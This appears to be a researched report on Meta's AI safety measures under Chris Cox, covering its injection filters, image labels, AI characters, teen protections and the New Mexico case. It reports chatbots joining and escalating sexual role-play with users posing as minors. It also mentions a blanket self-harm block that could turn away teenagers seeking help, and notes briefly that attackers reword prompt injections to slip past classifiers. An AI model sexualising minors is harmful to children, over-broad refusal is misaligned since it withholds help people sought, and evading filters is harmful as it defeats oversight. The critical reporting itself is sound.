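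Prompt Guard at least addresses the right problem. In its announcement, Meta said the second version detects more attacks than the first, but gave no detection rate. Like any classifier, Prompt Guard will miss some attacks and flag some harmless text. Misses are more serious here than in ordinary moderation, because an attacker can keep rewording a message until it passes, and can practise on a downloaded copy of the filter. Layers of checks make this harder, which is the argument for using LlamaFirewall. But an agent that can move money also needs firm limits on what it may do without approval, so that one missed attack does not cause serious harm.

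Meta acknowledges in its description of Llama Guard 4 that prompt injection may still bypass or alter the filter, and it refers developers to Prompt Guard 2.

The same release included CyberSecEval 4, which adds tests of defensive work to Meta's original focus on how much harm a model might do. One test, developed with the security company CrowdStrike, measures how well models help the staff who monitor an organisation for attacks. Another measures whether models can repair software flaws automatically.

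### Cox's keynote at LlamaCon

There is little sign that Cox explained these tools when he opened LlamaCon that day, though he had an obvious occasion to do so. Engadget's *LlamaCon 2025 live* (2025) covers his keynote of about half an hour, in which he discussed the new Meta AI app, future versions of Llama 4 and a system for finding objects in three-dimensional scenes, but it records no remark by him on safety. Winkler, in *Meta's LLM conference LlamaCon*, likewise describes a presentation mainly about the Llama 4 models.

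Neither account is a transcript, so Cox may have mentioned the protection tools in remarks that both left out, but they were evidently not a main theme. The tools had their own session, Deason's *New Protection tools for Llama developers* (2025), given by a Meta software engineer. Leaving technical material to an engineer is reasonable, but Cox was speaking to the developers who would have to install the filters, and a few sentences from the head of product might have persuaded more of them to do it.

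### Optional filters and an ageing release

Persuasion matters because the filters, like most of Meta's safety advice, are optional. Llama Guard is a separate program from the model it protects, so developers can leave it out without the technical skill needed to remove safety training. Some will do so for bad reasons, and others to save money, since Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion weights and needs its own graphics processor or a share of one.

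Purple Llama cannot stop a developer who means harm, because Meta can filter Meta AI for every user but cannot force developers to filter their own copies of Llama.

Meta still makes the tools available, but it is less clear that it is developing them. Its developer page, *Build the future of AI*, still offered "Llama Protections" in March 2026. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes Llama Guard 4 as the company's latest safeguard model and pairs it with Llama 4. There is no clear sign of a newer version, though Meta's own work has moved on to the Muse models. A filter finished in April 2025 cannot contain the polling dates and voting rules for the November 2026 midterms, so developers who still rely on it have to supply them.

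## Image labels and chatbot protections in Meta's own apps

In its own apps, Meta can mark every picture its image generator makes and filter every conversation with its chatbots. It can't do either with downloaded copies of Llama, so the apps are a fairer test of its safeguards. Cox oversaw the generative AI behind both features until mid-2025, but he said little in public about protecting their users.

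### Three marks on one picture

Meta launched its image generator in September 2023 as part of the Meta AI assistant. From the start, it put a visible mark on photorealistic pictures, according to Meta's *Building Generative AI Responsibly*, and began storing information about how each picture was made in the image file's metadata. Meta's *Building Generative AI Features Responsibly* explains that AI stickers got neither because they do not look like photographs and are unlikely to mislead anyone. That December, Meta also announced an invisible watermark, a pattern of pixel changes that software can detect but people cannot see.

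Suppose a man called Tom asks Meta AI for a photograph of a flooded hospital in his town.

1. Meta AI makes the picture and adds all three marks.
2. Tom crops the picture and cuts off the visible mark.
3. He sends it to a friend, who takes a screenshot. The screenshot is a new file, so the metadata is gone. The invisible watermark is in the pixels and will probably survive, though heavy editing could damage it.
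4. The friend posts the screenshot on Facebook. If Meta's software detects the watermark, Facebook adds a label. Another company's app would need software that can read Meta's watermark.
5. Other users see the label, if they look for it.

If Tom had used a generator that adds no marks, Meta's software would have had none to detect. ConnectSafely's *Parent's guide to generative AI*, which Meta publishes on its site, warns parents that people can upload AI images without a proper label. The labels work best when people aren't trying to deceive anyone, and a missing label is not evidence that a picture is real.

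### From "Made with AI" to "AI info"

Meta acknowledged in 2023 that the industry had no common standard for identifying AI content. In February 2024 Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, announced that Meta would also label images from other companies' generators when it found standard signals in the files. That same week the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, called the company's rules on manipulated media incoherent. The case concerned a misleading video of President Biden, which the rules did not cover because it had been edited without AI.

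Meta accepted much of the criticism. That April, it said it would label a wider range of video, audio and images "Made with AI" and mostly stop removing posts merely because someone had manipulated them.

Photographers soon found the label on real photographs. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, complained that it had appeared on his picture of a basketball game, and he suspected that a cropping tool in his Adobe software had triggered it. Editing programs can record the use of an AI tool in a file's metadata even when the photographer has only removed a speck of dust. Meta used that record to label the whole picture "Made with AI."

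In July 2024 Meta changed the label's wording to "AI info", which users could tap for an explanation. In September it moved the label into a menu for images that people had only edited with AI, but kept it in plain view for AI-generated images. The change was fairer to photographers but made the label less useful to everyone else. An edit that puts a gun in a real person's hand can do more damage than a wholly invented scene, and viewers now have to open a menu to learn that AI was involved.

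The Oversight Board remained dissatisfied with Meta's labelling. In a 2025 case about a supposed recording of Iraqi Kurdish politicians plotting to rig an election, it criticised Meta for labelling some copies and not others. Meta said it could automatically label only still images, not audio or video. In March 2026, in a case about a fake video of war damage in Israel, the Board objected that Meta relied too heavily on users to declare their own AI content. That is a serious weakness, since the people most likely to cause harm have the least reason to declare anything.

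Cox does not appear to have made any public statement on image labels. He spoke to Bloomberg in May 2024, the month Meta introduced its "Made with AI" label, and praised the quality of Meta's generated images. Bloomberg Live's incomplete transcript contains no remark about labelling them. The policy should be attributed to Meta, and its public defence mostly to Clegg.

### What Cox said about AI characters

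In September 2023 Meta introduced 28 AI characters alongside Meta AI. Several had celebrities' faces, including a Dungeon Master played by the rapper Snoop Dogg. Cox discussed the characters on 17 October at WSJ Tech Live, a Wall Street Journal conference. The newspaper's summary of its interview, *Q&A with Chris Cox on Meta's plans to incorporate generative AI* (2023), lists two subjects: how AI can improve group chats, and why Meta was giving chatbots personalities.

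He also made a commercial case. "There's a huge demand from business for better tools," he said, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Says Advertisers Want Better AI Chatbots*, and he called helping businesses one of AI's most important near-term uses. Neither account of the talk mentions safeguards. Both are short, so he may have discussed safeguards on stage, but the journalists evidently did not consider safety the main news.

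In July 2024, Meta launched AI Studio, which let users make their own characters. The launch announcement (Meta, 2024) quotes no executive, so it is not evidence of Cox's views. It has several paragraphs on uses such as cooking tips and memes, followed by one sentence on safety, which mentions having "policies and protections in place". Meta also promised clear labels on replies from chatbots that stand in for Instagram creators. User-made characters were harder to safeguard than Meta's original 28, because the company could no longer test each personality before release. Meta did not explain in the announcement how it would deal with this.

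### The protections Meta promised in 2023

Meta's own account of the original safeguards was much fuller. It described four layers:

- **Red-teaming.** Internal specialists and outside contractors spent thousands of hours on the chatbots, building on the earlier work on Llama 2. The risks they covered included sexually explicit content.
- **Fine-tuning.** As with Llama 2, Meta trained the chatbots on people's ratings of their replies. It used separate scoring models for safety and helpfulness, because one model struggled to balance the two. Engineers also gave the chatbots safety instructions and trained them on the resulting answers, which made the caution more habitual.
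- **Filters.** Classifiers, which work in much the same way as Llama Guard, checked prompts and replies. If one detected a likely violation, the software substituted a safe answer written in advance.
- **A gradual launch.** Meta released the chatbots as a beta, or trial version, in the United States first. It could then fix problems before more people had access.

The design is sensible because a bad reply has to get past both the training and the filters. But Clegg acknowledged its limits in an interview reported in Bloomberg's *Meta's Clegg Working to Prevent 'Inappropriate' Replies from New AI Chatbots* (2023). "We can't guarantee that they won't spew something inappropriate or something unwelcome," he said, adding that Meta could keep retraining the chatbots. He was right, and no competent engineer would have promised more. But Meta was therefore knowingly offering an imperfect product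 to children as young as 13.

Senator Edward Markey had already pressed Meta on that point in a letter that September. Markey (2023) recalled that Messenger Kids, Meta's messaging app for children aged 6 to 12, had let users that age get around protections against talking to strangers. He asked whether the company had researched how chatbots affect young users socially and emotionally, and requested any such research.

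In its reply, Meta (2023) cited no such research. The company said it consulted parents and experts, tested its models for age-appropriateness, and would notify parents when a supervised teenager first used a chatbot. These measures are useful, but they do not answer Markey's question, because a chatbot could pass every test for forbidden content and still be a bad companion for a lonely 14-year-old.

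### What journalists found

The earliest outside trials came in October 2023, before the characters were open to the general public, when Fortune asked several of them about their celebrities' businesses. Coco, who had the face of the TikTok star Charli D'Amelio, said that coffee made her jittery and she didn't really "do dunkin", although D'Amelio had a partnership with Dunkin. Tom Brady's character seemed not to recognise Brady's own line of snacks. Meta replied that the celebrities were like actors playing parts (Sternlicht, 2023, *Meta's AI characters played by celebrities like Charli D'Amelio and Tom Brady*).

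The trials showed that Meta had not prepared its characters for some very predictable questions, even though famous partners' contracts were at stake. They involved only a handful of questions about snacks, so they were not a safety test, and nobody was in danger.

The Wall Street Journal reported far more serious problems in April 2025. Over several months, its testers held hundreds of conversations with Meta's chatbots while posing as 13- to 17-year-olds, according to EMARKETER's *Meta's AI companions will cross the line with teens, researchers find*. Both Meta AI and user-made characters took part in sexual role-play, and sometimes escalated it, even when the user or the character was presented as a minor. They also did so in the voices of actors such as John Cena and Kristen Bell, whose contracts restricted such use.

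Meta did not deny the results but called the testing "manufactured", according to *Meta changes AI chatbots after report reveals they're happy to make things sexual* (Nusca, 2025). The criticism is partly fair, because testers who set out to get sexual replies cannot show how often ordinary teenagers receive them. But red-teaming is manufactured in the same way. Meta's own testers had spent thousands of hours writing prompts to provoke forbidden answers, including sexual ones, and the Journal's reporters did the same with an obvious scenario. The reporters also found that the chatbots sometimes escalated the conversations themselves, which is hard to blame on the user.

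Meta changed the chatbots' behaviour after the report. That May, while Cox was still in charge of the assistant, state attorneys general wrote to the company about the findings.

The most damaging evidence came from Meta's own chatbot guidelines, which stated that it was "acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual," according to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). Reuters had first reported this in August 2025. Meta told Reuters that the passage had been an error and that it was changing its policies. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* reports that Meta also described the passages as hypothetical examples rather than actual policy.

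These explanations do not help much, because people rely on a rulebook's examples to see what it allows, and "acceptable" is not an ambiguous word. The passage also matters because in 2023 Meta trained its chatbots using raters' judgments of whether replies were safe under company policy. If later raters worked from these guidelines, they would have marked a romantic reply to a child as safe, and the model would have learned that such replies were acceptable. More red-teaming would not have fixed that, since the testers would have been looking for breaches of the same policy. It is not known whether raters used the passage in this way, but training a model on policy-based ratings always carries this risk.

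### What the New Mexico filings show about who decided

The guidelines do not explain who wanted looser rules. Internal messages made public in January 2026 are more helpful. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had sued Meta in December 2023 for failing to protect children on Facebook and Instagram, and he obtained the messages for that case. Reuters' account of them covers the first months of 2024, and some of the evidence is second-hand:

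| Person or group | Position in the documents | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ravi Sinha, head of child safety policy | Romantic characters under 18, made for adults, were not "advisable or defensible" | His own message |
| Antigone Davis, global safety head | Agreed that staff should push to block them | Her own reply |
| Nick Clegg | Thought Meta's approach to sexualised companions unwise | His own email |
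| Mark Zuckerberg | Wanted explicit chats blocked for younger teenagers at least, but fewer restrictions overall than staff proposed; rejected parental controls | Employees' messages and a meeting summary |
| "GenAI leadership" | Resisted a parental off switch and cited Zuckerberg's decision | An employee's message |

Clegg feared that sexual interactions might become teenagers' main use of the companions. "Is that really what we want these products to be known for," he asked, a blunter warning than anything he had said in public.

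Meta accused the state of cherry-picking. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that even these documents show Zuckerberg directing that younger users should not have explicit chatbots and that adults should not create under-age ones for romance. He is right, and the simplest version of the accusation, that Zuckerberg wanted sexual chatbots for children, is therefore unfair. But this does not answer the complaint about parental controls. The documents Reuters described include nothing written by Zuckerberg himself, so his reasons remain uncertain.

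Reuters does not name Cox. "GenAI leadership" could include him, since he oversaw the group when the employee wrote that message in March 2024. It could equally mean Al-Dahle or managers below him. Cox was responsible for the organisation whose leaders resisted the off switch, but nothing here shows that he personally resisted it or knew of the argument.

In March 2026 a jury found 75,000 violations of New Mexico's consumer law and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026). In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance and ordered the company to pay another $567 million. Most of the case concerned social media rather than AI, so the decisions are not a judgment on the chatbot safeguards as such.

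Biedscheid's order includes restrictions on AI chatbots. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that they would apply only in New Mexico and have no deadline, and that Meta has said it will appeal. Techdirt's *New Mexico Judge Appoints Himself Meta's New Product Manager* (2026) calls Meta a terrible company but still objects to a judge redesigning its products.

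### Protections for teenagers now

Meta began tightening its rules before the case reached trial. In autumn 2025 it said it was blocking its chatbots from discussing self-harm, suicide and disordered eating with teenagers. That October it announced parental controls for AI characters, about nineteen months after employees described Zuckerberg rejecting them. In January 2026 it paused all access to the characters for teenagers until a version with those controls was ready.

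Teenagers could still use Meta AI. Under the default setting for their accounts, Meta trains the assistant to refuse sexual or romantic conversation and requests for alcoholic drink recipes. Parents can choose a stricter setting, Limited Content, which makes it decline a broader range of requests.

In July 2026, Meta introduced alerts for parents whose teenagers discuss suicide or self-harm with its assistant (Meta, 2026). An AI system looks for signs of risk, including subtle ones, and a person reviews each conversation it flags before Meta contacts the parents. This review is valuable because many flags will be false alarms, as with any filter for something rare. When the teenager's meaning is unclear, Meta still alerts the parents. It is also building a way to contact emergency services when a user of any age seems to be in immediate danger.

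Larry Magid, who runs the family safety group ConnectSafely, praised the balance between privacy and protection in Meta's announcement. His group also writes the parents' guide on Meta's website, so he is not an independent judge. The main limitation is that alerts go only to parents who use Instagram's supervision tools. The alerts launched in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, with the rest of the world to follow by the end of the year. Teenagers without a supervising parent still get the helpline number and the advice to talk to an adult.

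Meta also asked more than 75 clinicians to review the assistant's answers to hundreds of prompts about suicide and self-harm. It is using their comments to make the assistant acknowledge a teenager's feelings and avoid ending the conversation too abruptly. This is better than the blanket block of 2025, which kept a chatbot from giving dangerous advice but risked turning away a child who had just asked for help.

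All of these rules depend on Meta knowing a user's age. A 14-year-old who has registered as an adult gets the chatbot meant for adults, unless Meta's age-estimation systems detect the false age.

Meta is winding down AI Studio. Since 10 August 2026, nobody has been able to create or edit characters there. Meta attributed this to its focus on products built with Muse Spark, not to safety. Existing characters remain active and are moving to newer models, so Meta still has to moderate the characters users created over the previous two years.
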